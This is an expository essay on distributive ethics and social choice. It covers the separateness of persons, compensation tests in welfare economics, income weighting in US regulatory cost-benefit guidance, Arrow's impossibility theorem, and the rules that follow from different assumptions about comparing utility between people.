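Steuwer separates two objections that are easy to confuse. One is to the argument for utilitarianism that begins with a single person's prudence, and the other is to what utilitarianism recommends. The first objection seems right, because Ann's willingness to suffer for her own benefit is no evidence that she should suffer for Ben's. But utilitarianism could still be right. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, agreed that the distinction between persons is fundamental and thought that his theory had other support. Rawls himself claims only that extending the reasoning from one person to society is the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism.

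In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit quotes an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would help the child with the handicap, while moving to a suburb would help the healthy child substantially more. Nagel thinks that helping the child with the handicap is still more urgent. If a single child stood to get both the burdens and the benefits, the parent could simply ask which were greater.

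In *The justification of equality* (1978), Nagel bases such judgements on a separate concern for each person, reached by taking up each point of view in turn. According to Steuwer, Nagel considers choosing whatever is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable, though he doubts that this is a complete solution. The aim is to come as close as possible to unanimity, but the result depends on how we measure unacceptability. Ann loses 5 if the trade goes ahead, and Ben misses out on 10 if it does not. Ben has the greater complaint if we compare what each has at stake, but Ann does if we compare how badly off each could end up, because she would be at −5 and he would be no lower than zero. Nagel uses the second measure, which gives absolute priority to the worst off.

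Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another ...". Ord's example is a good reason to doubt the general claim, which implies that trades people willingly make for themselves are wrong. The example doesn't count against the claim about two people, because nobody in it suffers for someone else's pleasure.

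Ord reads Popper as offering only a rule of thumb for public policy. Vinding replies that the remark comes from a footnote that contains no such restriction, and that Popper wrote elsewhere that we should never try to balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Vinding has the better case, but this dispute is only about what Popper meant.

### Does Ann have to be compensated?

The usual explanation of why the two kinds of trade-off differ is that Ann is compensated when she suffers for her own later benefit, but not when she suffers for Ben's. Utilitarians reply that an outcome can be better without compensating everyone who loses. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) compares a papercut with a beheading. Saving you from beheading doesn't compensate me for my papercut, but it is obviously more important. *Separateness of Persons* cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's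 point that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts some uncompensated losses.

This reply is right about compensation, because if every uncompensated loss counted decisively against a change, nobody would have to give up anything to help anyone else. But the reply does not show that Ben's 10 outweighs Ann's 5. Leximin also prefers the papercut to the beheading, so the example doesn't support adding up in particular. The same goes for redistributive taxes, which take from people who are better off, whereas Ann would end up worse off than anyone else. David Brink (1993) argues in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* that a version of utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. The rule in the last column of the table is a simple example of such a view.

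Even if the outcome in which Ben gains 10 is better, that doesn't settle whether anyone may force Ann to bring it about. Robert Nozick, whom Steuwer quotes, objected to using one person for another's benefit because the person used has only one life and gets nothing in return that outweighs the sacrifice. One can accept that objection without deciding which outcome is better.

### Suffering that no one else's happiness can outweigh

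The table counts suffering below zero three times, so a large enough gain for Ben would still outweigh Ann's loss. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that some suffering is too deep for that. He compares populations of different sizes and uses each person's lifetime welfare, with zero as the point below which a life is not worth living. The argument has two main premises:

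- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only barely not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse overall, even if each bad life is only barely not worth living.

Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that adding the same unaffected people to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking.

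He first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of barely bad lives. By adding lives step by step, we could then show that two tortured lives were at least as good as 2k barely bad ones, three at least as good as 3k, and so on, which would eventually contradict the first premise.

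By the second premise, however many blissful lives we add to the world, also adding enough barely bad lives would make the whole addition worse than adding nobody. Replacing all those barely bad lives with a single tortured one would make the result worse still. So no number of blissful lives, however good, can make up for adding one tortured life.

Ord's worse-for-everyone argument does not refute this conclusion. Mogensen begins with lifetime welfare, which already reflects any trades people make within their own lives. Someone who accepts 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness has a better life.

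Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some terrible lives. He suggests this problem might be less serious if the threshold for a tortured life is so low that nobody ever reaches it, or if there are reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which population is better. He also doubts that the conclusion is supported by Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, because readers may object to what the citizens do to the child regardless of which outcome is better. When he imagines the child suffering in a distant country for reasons unconnected with the city's happiness, he no longer thinks that sparing her would justify destroying that happiness.

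Giving up the structural assumptions does not help much. Without the assumption that all populations are comparable, for example, a similar conclusion still follows for some larger number of tortured lives. Simply adding up welfare avoids the argument by rejecting the first premise. If a tortured life has a welfare of −1,000 and a slightly bad life −1, then 1,001 slightly bad lives are worse than one tortured life. By the same arithmetic, enough slightly bad lives are worse than billions of tortured ones, which many people find hard to believe. One can instead reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of slightly bad ones. People's willingness to suffer for their own benefit cannot settle which premise to reject, because both premises weigh some people's lives against other people's.

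## Can compensating the losers restore agreement?

Under Wicksell's scheme, Ann could pay Cal out of her gains to win his consent to a policy that harms him. In the late 1930s, economists also began using the possibility of compensation to test whether a change makes a society better off, even if nobody pays.

They wanted such a test because Robbins had challenged the usual argument for redistribution. Earlier economists had often argued that moving income from rich to poor raises total welfare, since an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Robbins agreed that one person gets less from each further pound, but denied that a rich man must therefore get less from a pound than a poor man does. The rich man might be better at turning money into satisfaction, and the two men's purchases could not rule this out. In 1938 Robbins retold the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's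 doctrine because he claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but did not think he could refute him scientifically.

Roy Harrod pointed out that economists could give little advice if they were not allowed to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. They could not even call Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, an improvement, because people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no weighing was necessary, because the government could have taxed those who gained from cheaper grain and restored the landowners' incomes, with something left over. He thought that whether the government should actually pay the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

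### The two tests

Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test for a change from x to y.

- **Kaldor's test:** y passes if the people who gain from the change could compensate those who lose and still be better off than under x.
- **Hicks's test:** y passes if the people who would lose from the change could not pay the others enough to give it up and still be better off than under y.

Under Kaldor's test, y passes against x if there is a way of redistributing the goods available in y that everyone prefers to x. Under Hicks's test, y passes against x if there is no way of redistributing the goods available in x that everyone prefers to y. So y passes Hicks's test against x exactly when x fails Kaldor's test against y.

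Suppose moving from policy P to policy R benefits Ann and Ben but harms Cal. Ann would pay up to $100 for the move and Ben up to $20, while Cal would need at least $50 to accept it. If Ann pays Cal $60, all three prefer the result, R+, to P. Weak Pareto then ranks R+ above P without comparing welfare between people.

But the three of them agree only that R+ is better than P. If Ann keeps the $60, Cal is worse off than he was under P and has as much reason to object as before. Someone could consistently rank R+ first, P second and R last. To conclude that R is better than P, Kaldor needs a further premise, and the obvious one is that R is at least as good as R+. R and R+ differ only in whether Ann or Cal has the $60, so that premise is a judgement about distribution. Amartya Sen has made the same complaint, arguing that if the winners do pay, the ordinary Pareto principle is enough, and if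 they don't, the fact that they could have paid is no justification to the losers.

Actually paying the losers also has practical problems. Losers have a reason to exaggerate, much as Buchanan and Tullock's hold-outs do, and the cost of raising the money may use up the surplus.

### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a flaw in Kaldor's test that does not depend on anyone's views about fairness. In state 1, Ann has two loaves and Ben has one apple. In state 2, Ann has one loaf and Ben has two apples. Both prefer one loaf and one apple to two loaves or two apples, and both prefer more of either food to less.

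| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | two loaves | one apple |
| State 1, after Ann gives Ben a loaf | one loaf | a loaf and an apple |
| State 2 | one loaf | two apples |
| State 2, after Ben gives Ann an apple | a loaf and an apple | one apple |

Moving from state 1 to state 2 benefits Ben and harms Ann, but Ben could then give Ann one of his apples. She would have a loaf and an apple, which she prefers to her original two loaves, and he would still have the one apple he started with. State 2 therefore passes the test against state 1.

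A move from state 2 to state 1 benefits Ann and harms Ben, but Ann could then give Ben a loaf. He would have a loaf and an apple, which he prefers to two apples, and she would have one loaf, as she does in state 2. So state 1 passes the compensation test against state 2. In both cases the person who compensates the other only breaks even, but if the food can be divided, giving slightly less than a full apple or loaf leaves both people better off.

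Hicks's test instead rejects the change in both directions, because the loser could always bribe the winner to stay put. Scitovsky proposed requiring a change to pass both tests, which avoids the contradiction here by leaving the two states unranked. In 1955 William Gorman showed that even this double test can rank a longer list of options in a circle.

The example also shows what is wrong with the premise Kaldor needs, that redistributing a given stock of food never makes an outcome better or worse. If that were true, state 1 would be exactly as good as its redistributed version. Strong Pareto ranks that version above state 2, because Ann has the same in both and Ben has something he prefers. State 2 would likewise be as good as its own redistributed version, which strong Pareto ranks above state 1. Each state would then be better than the other, which is impossible. Anyone who accepts strong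 Pareto must therefore reject the idea that distribution never matters, at least as a general rule about goods.

Here state 1 has more bread and state 2 has more fruit, so we can't say which has the larger total until we know who will get what. This is a problem for economists, who often describe their task as making the pie larger before anyone divides it. Cost-benefit analysts can reasonably ignore such reversals much of the time, because a small project that barely affects prices is unlikely to produce one, but they still need a reason to call an uncompensated change an improvement.

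### What a dollar measures

Cost-benefit analysis applies Kaldor's idea by estimating what the winners would pay for a change, subtracting what the losers would need to be paid to accept it, and favouring the change if the result is positive. For the move from P to R, the result is $100 + $20 − $50 = $70. This calculation only approximates Kaldor's test. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the result can be positive even when the winners could not fully compensate the losers, because the compensation payments would themselves change prices.

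How much people will pay depends on how much they have. Suppose a city must run a noisy night bus past either Ann's home or Cal's. Ann earns $100,000 a year and Cal earns $10,000. Assume that losing a given percentage of income is equally bad for both, and that the noise would be as bad for each as losing 1 per cent. Ann would pay $1,000 to avoid it and Cal would pay $100, so by the calculation the bus should go past Cal's home. If the noise were five times as bad for him as for her, he would still pay only about $490, and the result would be the same.

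More generally, let v be the amount a person would pay for a small change, negative if the change harms her, and let λ be the welfare she gets from one more dollar. Her welfare then changes by roughly λv. Adding up welfare means summing λv across people, but cost-benefit analysis sums v, which is the same as multiplying each person's change in welfare by 1/λ before summing. Under the assumption about percentages, λ is proportional to 1/income, so the multiplier is proportional to income, and a unit of Ann's welfare counts ten times as much as a unit of Cal's.

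The assumption about percentages is an interpersonal comparison, as a follower of Robbins may object, but so is the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. The analyst needs that second assumption to treat the $1,000 and the $100 as measures of who would be harmed more. She can avoid both assumptions by saying that the total measures only dollars, but then a larger total gives her no grounds for calling one bus route better than the other.

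### Do the gains even out?

Hicks defended the practice in 1941 by arguing that if a society always chooses the policies with the largest net benefits, a person who loses from one will probably gain from others, and almost everyone should end up better off.

Suppose each policy gives a person $30 or costs her $20, with equal probability and independently of the other policies. Her expected gain after a hundred policies is $500, and the probability that she has lost money overall is about 1.8 per cent. That is a low risk for a rule that compensates nobody, but in a city of a million it would leave about 18,000 people worse off.

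The result depends on everyone having the same chance of winning. If Cal wins only 35 times in a hundred, he gains $1,050 and loses $1,300, and more policies make him worse off. The bus example shows why that might happen: a rule that follows willingness to pay will repeatedly put noise and dirt where people can least afford to avoid them. Some losses are also too large for later gains to make up, such as being killed by a factory's pollution. So Hicks's defence works best for small, varied policies in a society without large differences in income. Even there, it supports following the rule over a long period rather than each policy taken alone, as Parfit's argument about the extra minutes of life does.

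### Leaving distribution to taxes

Another defence is that regulators should choose whatever yields the largest total, and if the result is unfair, Congress can correct it with taxes and transfers. In *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, Jack Lienke (2023) calls this the traditional justification for ignoring equity in cost-benefit analysis.

In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell gave economists a reason to prefer this division of labour. Suppose courts made rich defendants pay more than the harm they caused, in order to help poorer victims. Earning more would expose people to higher damages, which would discourage work much as an income tax does. Rich people would also spend too much on avoiding accidents. An income tax that moved the same amount of money would avoid this overspending, so it could leave both rich and poor better off.

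This is a good argument for redistributing through taxes when a government will actually do so. If Congress leaves the tax code alone, Cal gets the bus and no money, and he is again someone whom others could have compensated but didn't. An income tax is also a poor way to compensate him, because it depends on what he earns and not on which street he lives in. More fundamentally, anyone who makes this defence concedes that distribution affects which outcome is better, and denies only that regulators should deal with it.

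### What official guidance requires

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB identifies the option with the largest net benefits as the most efficient one, ignoring distribution, and asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses. That version had guided agencies for twenty years when OMB proposed a replacement, according to a comparison by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023).

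The replacement, OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), has a much longer section on distribution. It lets agencies decide whether to estimate effects on different groups, such as people in different income ranges, and allows them to calculate net benefits with income weights. As Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, agencies could base those weights on the marginal utility of income, the λ in the formula above. If λ is proportional to 1/income, Cal's $100 counts as much as Ann's $1,000, and the bus routes tie. OMB calls the usual method "traditionally-weighted", which is accurate because counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights.

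According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 revision covered proposed rules from March 2024 and most other final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), that told OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did on 12 February. In April its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes. A White House list of OMB memoranda through June 2026 includes no later change to Circular A-4, so the 2003 version is current.

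Agencies that follow it can still report who gains and who loses, and the 1993 executive order behind the requirement lists "distributive impacts" and equity among the benefits to be maximised. But the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found that agencies rarely carry out a general analysis of who benefits and who pays.

The current method works especially badly for taxes and transfers, which are supposed to take care of distribution. As Lienke points out, Congress often leaves the details of its transfer programmes to agencies, which must then analyse the rules they write. In *Reforming regulation*, Greg Leiserson (2026) estimates that roughly half of the rules subject to White House review from 2002 to 2023 concerned transfers. Formal analysis assigns a transfer no net benefit, because one party's gain cancels another's loss, so only the administrative and compliance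 costs remain. In 2024, the Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one of the measures, its analysis left out the lost tax revenue and found only one material effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs for businesses.

The cancelling depends on giving every dollar the same weight. The 2023 guidance allowed agencies to enter a payment as a cost to one party and a benefit to the other, and the two entries can differ if dollars are weighted by income. Leiserson would instead exempt tax and transfer rules from the requirement and let agencies choose the analysis that suits each rule. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Sloan Speck, 2026) excerpts an essay in which Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant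 add that economic analysis can still help officials judge whether the redistribution is worth its compliance costs. To judge that, officials have to decide how much a dollar matters to the people who receive it and to the people who pay it.

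## What must be added to rank outcomes when preferences conflict?

To weigh a dollar that Ann pays against a dollar that Cal receives, an official has to compare two people. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). He asked how a society could rank its options using only each person's own ranking. In a book published in 1951, he showed that no rule can do this while meeting five conditions that each look mild on their own.

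### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever rankings people turn out to have. Counting ties, three people can rank three policies in 2,197 different combinations, and the rule must cover all of them.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
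- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone places a third option.
- Nondictatorship: nobody's preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule satisfies all five.

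Majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal vote on how to share $100 and each wants as much as possible. Ben and Cal would vote to replace a split of $50, $50 and $0, in that order, with one of $0, $60 and $40. Ann and Cal would then vote to replace that with $40, $0 and $60, and Ann and Ben would vote to return to the first split.

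Arrow's proof covers every possible rule. As the economist Cato notes, most versions have two steps. Both concern decisive groups. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the whole society decisive.

The first step shows that if a group prevails over opposition on one pair of options, it prevails on every pair. Suppose society ranks x above y when Ben and Cal prefer x and Ann prefers y. Add a third option, z, and let Ben and Cal rank x first, y second and z third, while Ann ranks y above both x and z. Society ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by weak Pareto, so it must rank x above z. We left open how Ann ranks x against z, and by independence society's ranking of x and z depends only on how each person ranks those two. So whenever Ben and Cal prefer x to z, society ranks x above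 z, whatever Ann prefers. Repeating the argument with other options extends this result to every pair.

The second step shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one. Suppose Ben and Cal are decisive together, and the three people have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | z | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z |
| Cal | y | z | x |

Ben and Cal both prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. Only Ben prefers x to z. If society ranks x above z, Ben prevails against both of the others on that pair, and so, by the first step, on every pair. If society doesn't rank x above z, it ranks z at least as high as x. Since it ranks y above z, it must also rank y above x. Only Cal prefers y to x, so Cal then prevails on every pair. Either Ben or Cal is therefore a dictator. The same reasoning reduces a larger decisive group, even one of a million people,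 step by step to a single person.

Weak Pareto, the unanimity condition, makes the whole society decisive at the start of the proof, and the first step uses it again to show that a group able to decide one pair of outcomes can decide every pair.

### Which condition can we do without?

Unrestricted domain is too strong a requirement when we know something about people's preferences in advance. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a circle if the options form a line, each person likes an option less the further it lies from his or her favourite, and the number of voters is odd. These conditions may hold when three people choose the temperature of a shared pot of porridge, but they don't hold when three people share $100, as the votes above show. Conflicts over shares are the ones that Pareto doesn't settle.

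Relaxing social ordering helps little. One could require only "better than" to be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C, without requiring the same of "equally good". Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that there is then some group whose preferences society follows whenever its members agree. Each member can also prevent society from ranking an option above one he or she prefers. If the group includes everybody, the result is the already rejected convention of calling options equally good when people disagree about them.

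Without independence, many more rules are possible. The Borda count, for example, gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose there are four options, with four points for first place and one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, A beats B by 10 to 9, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before. This gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. The Borda count is also a poor measure of welfare, because it treats the number of options ranked between A and B as a sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other, and that number depends on which options are on the list.

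### Why measuring each person separately isn't enough

Arrow's rules use only rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework to let rules use utility numbers, which can show how much each person gains or loses. But he proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if utilities are cardinal and cannot be compared between people.

The reason is that independence lets the rule use only people's utilities for the two options being ranked. Ann's utilities of 4 for Q and 9 for R can become 0 and 1 on another permissible scale, or 0 and 1,000. Because her two numbers can become any other two in the same order, they show only which option she prefers. We could learn something about the size of the difference between her utilities for Q and R by comparing it with the difference between those for P and Q, but Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis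 Approach* that this requires a third option, which independence excludes.

Without comparisons of utility between people, we also can't use the plain sum to rank outcomes. Multiplying Cal's utilities by ten raises the total for Q from 10 to 37 and the total for R from 13 to 22, which reverses their ranking.

A rule also leaves out something important if it cannot compare how well off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and someone proposes moving money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If their fortunes were swapped and the same transfer from Peter to Paul were proposed, Paul, now rich, would still be in favour, and Peter, now poor, would still be against. Since their preferences are the same in both cases, a rule based only on preferences has to treat taking from the rich and taking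 from the poor alike.

Making the rule depend directly on people's wealth instead would conflict with strong Pareto, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose a rule covers every possible set of utility functions and ranks two options the same way whenever everyone's utilities for those two options are the same. If it also treats options as equally good when each person is equally well off under both, it can use no information except the utilities. That last requirement is the indifference clause of strong Pareto, which someone who values fairness for its own sake had reason to doubt. Those who keep it must get the extra information they need by comparing one person's utilities with another's.

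### If we can compare gains and losses

Suppose we can compare gains and losses but not levels. We can then say that Ann's gain of 5 from the move to R is larger than Cal's loss of 2, but not that Cal is worse off than Ann. Adding a different constant to each person's utilities changes nothing we can compare, so it must not change the ranking of outcomes.

This settles the choice between Q and R. If we subtract 4 from all of Ann's utilities, 3 from Ben's and 1 from Cal's, Q changes from 4, 3 and 3 to 0, 0 and 2, and R changes from 9, 3 and 1 to 5, 0 and 0. By anonymity, giving the 2 to Cal is as good as giving it to Ann, so Q is as good as an outcome with 2, 0 and 0. Strong Pareto ranks 5, 0 and 0 above that outcome, so R is better than Q.

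Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that the argument works generally. If gains and losses can be compared between people but welfare levels cannot, strong Pareto and anonymity require ranking outcomes by the unweighted sum of welfare. Roberts explains that without anonymity, the possible rules are weighted sums, in which some people may count more than others.

This derivation is a strong argument for adding up welfare because it doesn't assume that welfare adds up. But Cal's case rests on his being the worst off, and the subtraction removes that information. Before it, he has 1 under R and everybody else has at least 3. Afterwards, he and Ben both have 0. The subtraction is justified only if nobody can tell who is worse off, or if who is worse off doesn't affect which outcome is better. The first is hard to believe when people are starving, and critics of utilitarianism deny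 the second.

### If we can compare levels

Suppose we can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains and losses. Cal is worse off under R than Ann is under Q, but we can't tell whether he loses more than she gains, because we can change the welfare scale in any way that keeps the order and is the same for everyone.

Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that leximin, the rule that gives priority to the worst off, follows from strong Pareto, anonymity and a condition about fairness. The condition applies when a choice affects only two people, they prefer different options, and one of them is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen. The option that is better for the worse-off person is then at least as good as the other. Q and R fit this description, since Ben has 3 under both and Cal has less than Ann under both, so Q is at least as good as R. Q is in fact better than R, because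 the condition would make Q at least as good even if Cal had only 2 under it, and strong Pareto ranks the actual Q above that version.

The condition is extremely demanding. It would favour Q even if Ann stood to gain a million units instead of 5 and Cal stood to lose only a thousandth of a unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers started from a weaker condition, minimal equity, which requires only that in at least one conflict of this kind, the option that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good as the other. Almost anyone would accept that. But they also assumed separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice don't influence the ranking, and these modest assumptions again lead to leximin.

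The extra strength comes from not allowing the rule to compare gains and losses. Suppose the only trade-off we accept is in the choice between Q and R, where Ann has 9 or 4 and Cal has 3 or 1. A change of scale that keeps the order can turn 9, 4, 3 and 1 into 1,000,000, 4, 3 and 2.999. If gains and losses are not comparable, the ranking must stay the same. Separability means that Ben's level of welfare does not matter, and anonymity means that it does not matter which person is Ann. Accepting one sensible trade-off therefore commits us to every trade-off with the same order of welfare levels, however lopsided. Someone who finds the million-unit case absurd is comparing gains and losses, and so has a reason to reject the assumption that only levels are comparable.

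Comparing welfare levels does not by itself favour the worst off either. Blackorby and Bossert report that without minimal equity, anonymous rules of this kind can rank outcomes by the welfare at any fixed position in the distribution. Ranking policies by the welfare of the best-off person would put R first, while using the welfare of the person in the middle would make Q and R equal.

### If we can compare both

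Most people who compare welfare between individuals compare both levels and differences. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, even with both kinds of comparison, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity leave only leximin and the plain sum in a society of at least three people. The sum rule still allows some freedom in how to rank options whose totals are equal.

A further condition, continuity, can decide between them. It requires that small changes in utility do not produce large changes in the ranking. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum. Leximin violates continuity. If R gave Cal slightly less than 3, leximin would rank Q above R, no matter how small the difference was. If R gave him exactly 3, leximin would rank R above Q, because Ann does better under R. The ranking reverses without the two ever being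 equally good. Many people take this as a reason to doubt absolute priority for the worst off, but a defender can reply that a moral rule need not be continuous. Chang's rule that any right overrides any saving, however large, was not continuous either.

Someone who rejects leximin need not accept the plain sum. Roberts shows that the theorem relies on restrictive assumptions about which utility comparisons are available. Suppose we judge that utilities of 8 and 14 for two people are exactly as good as 10 each. If we can compare only levels and differences, halving or doubling everyone's distance from 10 can't change the ranking, so 9 and 12 must also be as good as 10 each, and so must 6 and 18. We may want the compensation for inequality to grow faster than the inequality itself, but no rule restricted to this information can reflect that. Nor can such a rule take into account whether everyone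 is destitute or everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the ranking.

### Adding up something other than welfare

A richer scale allows a third family of rules. A theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1960 implies that any rule for three or more people that satisfies strong Pareto, continuity and separability ranks outcomes by a sum. The rule applies an increasing function to each person's utility and adds the results. If the rule is also anonymous, the function is the same for everyone.

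The argument relies most on separability. Ben has 3 under both Q and R, and separability requires Q and R to be ranked the same way if he has 300 under both. Someone who cares about the gap between rich and poor, or about how each person compares with the average, might object, because raising Ben to 300 changes those comparisons. The condition will seem natural to people who think that only those with something at stake should influence a decision.

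If the function is a straight line, the result is the plain sum. If it flattens as utility rises, the rule is prioritarian, meaning a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. How much more depends on the function. Adding the square roots of everyone's utilities gives 5.46 for Q and 5.73 for R, so R still ranks higher. Adding logarithms, which flatten faster, gives 3.58 for Q and 3.30 for R, so Q ranks higher. Debreu's conditions do not require the function to flatten. Adding the squares of positive utilities also satisfies them, and this favours people who are already well off. A prioritarian therefore needs an extra premise in favour of equality.

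Prioritarian rules also need more information about welfare. Adding 100 to everyone's utilities leaves every difference unchanged but makes the sum of the logarithms higher for R than for Q. Such a rule therefore makes sense only if zero has a meaning of its own, perhaps as the point at which a life stops being worth living. Blackorby and Bossert describe the rules that remain when zero is fixed and only the size of the unit is arbitrary. These rules raise welfare to some power and may give extra weight to welfare below zero. The rule that counted Ann's suffering below zero three times, and so rejected her sacrifice for Ben, is one of them.

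The table collects these results. They all assume that the rule covers all possible utilities, always produces a ranking, and satisfies independence. Those that include separability hold for three or more people.

| Moral conditions | What we can compare between people | Rule | Higher of Q and R | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto, nondictatorship | Nothing | None exists | – | Arrow 1951, Sen 1970 |
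| Strong Pareto, anonymity | Differences | Plain sum | R | d'Aspremont and Gevers 1977 |
| Strong Pareto, anonymity, Hammond's equity condition | Levels | Leximin | Q | Hammond 1976 |
| Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Levels | Leximin | Q | d'Aspremont and Gevers 1977 |
| Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Levels and differences | Plain sum (ties aside) or leximin | Either | Deschamps and Gevers 1978 |
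| Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | Levels and differences | Plain sum | R | Maskin 1978 |
| Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | Everything on one fixed scale | Sum of transformed utilities | Depends on the function | Debreu 1960 |

### Nash's product of gains

All these theorems assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. To avoid this assumption, some economists have looked for a rule that gives the same answer whatever scale each person's utility is measured on.

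John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Among the options that leave nobody below that point, it selects the one with the largest product of gains. Multiplying all of Cal's utilities by ten, including his utility at the disagreement point, multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged.

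If all three people would have zero without an agreement, the products are 8 for P, 36 for Q and 27 for R, so the rule selects Q. The rule needs no common scale, but it still compares people's gains in a less obvious way. Moving from Q to R multiplies Ann's gain by 2.25 and divides Cal's by 3, and Q ranks higher because 3 is greater than 2.25. Under the rule, doubling one person's gain exactly makes up for halving another's, which is a moral judgement about how to trade one person's interests against another's.

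The ranking also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each person gets without an agreement. If that is P, R is excluded because Cal would lose by it, and Q is the only improvement. Suppose instead that without an agreement Ben and Cal would have zero but Ann could get 3 by herself. Ann then gains 1 from Q and 6 from R. The products become 9 for Q and 18 for R, so R wins. The two policies are unchanged, but Ann's stronger fallback has brought her the one she prefers. This is a plausible prediction of what bargainers would agree to, but it supports a claim about which outcome is better only if Ann was entitled to that fallback.

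Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, raise the further objection that Nash's solution does not always agree with a social ranking that follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under that theory, the value of a lottery is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability, so a lottery can never be better than the best of its possible results. In the example, with zero as everyone's disagreement point, a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of R and a 65 per cent chance of Q gives Ann an expected utility of 5.75, Ben 3 and Cal 2.3. The product is about 39.7, which is higher than for either policy alone, so Nash's rule ranks the lottery above both. A supporter of the rule could answer that the lottery is fairer than either policy because it gives both Ann and Cal a chance.

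### Putting everyone on the same range

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities across people. Multiplying Cal's original numbers by ten doesn't change his rescaled utilities.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy Q | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 2.29 |
| Policy R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

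The rule ranks Q first by assuming that the difference between the best and worst options matters equally to everyone. If the original numbers measured welfare on a common scale, the rule counts Ann's range of 7 units, Ben's of 1 and Cal's of 2 all as 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equating everyone's best outcomes, and everyone's worst, could make comparisons meaningful on the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The same entry raises the problem of expensive tastes. A person who is miserable without fine wine would have the same claim as one who is miserable without food, if that is the worst that could happen to each of them.

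The result also depends on which options are included. Without P, Ann and Cal each have one option at 1 and the other at 0, and Q and R tie. If we put P back and add a policy S that gives Ann 4, Ben 3 and Cal −7, nobody would choose S, because Q is just as good for Ann and Ben and far better for Cal. But S widens Cal's range, so R now gives him 0.8 instead of 0. This raises the total for R to 2.8, and R now ranks above Q.

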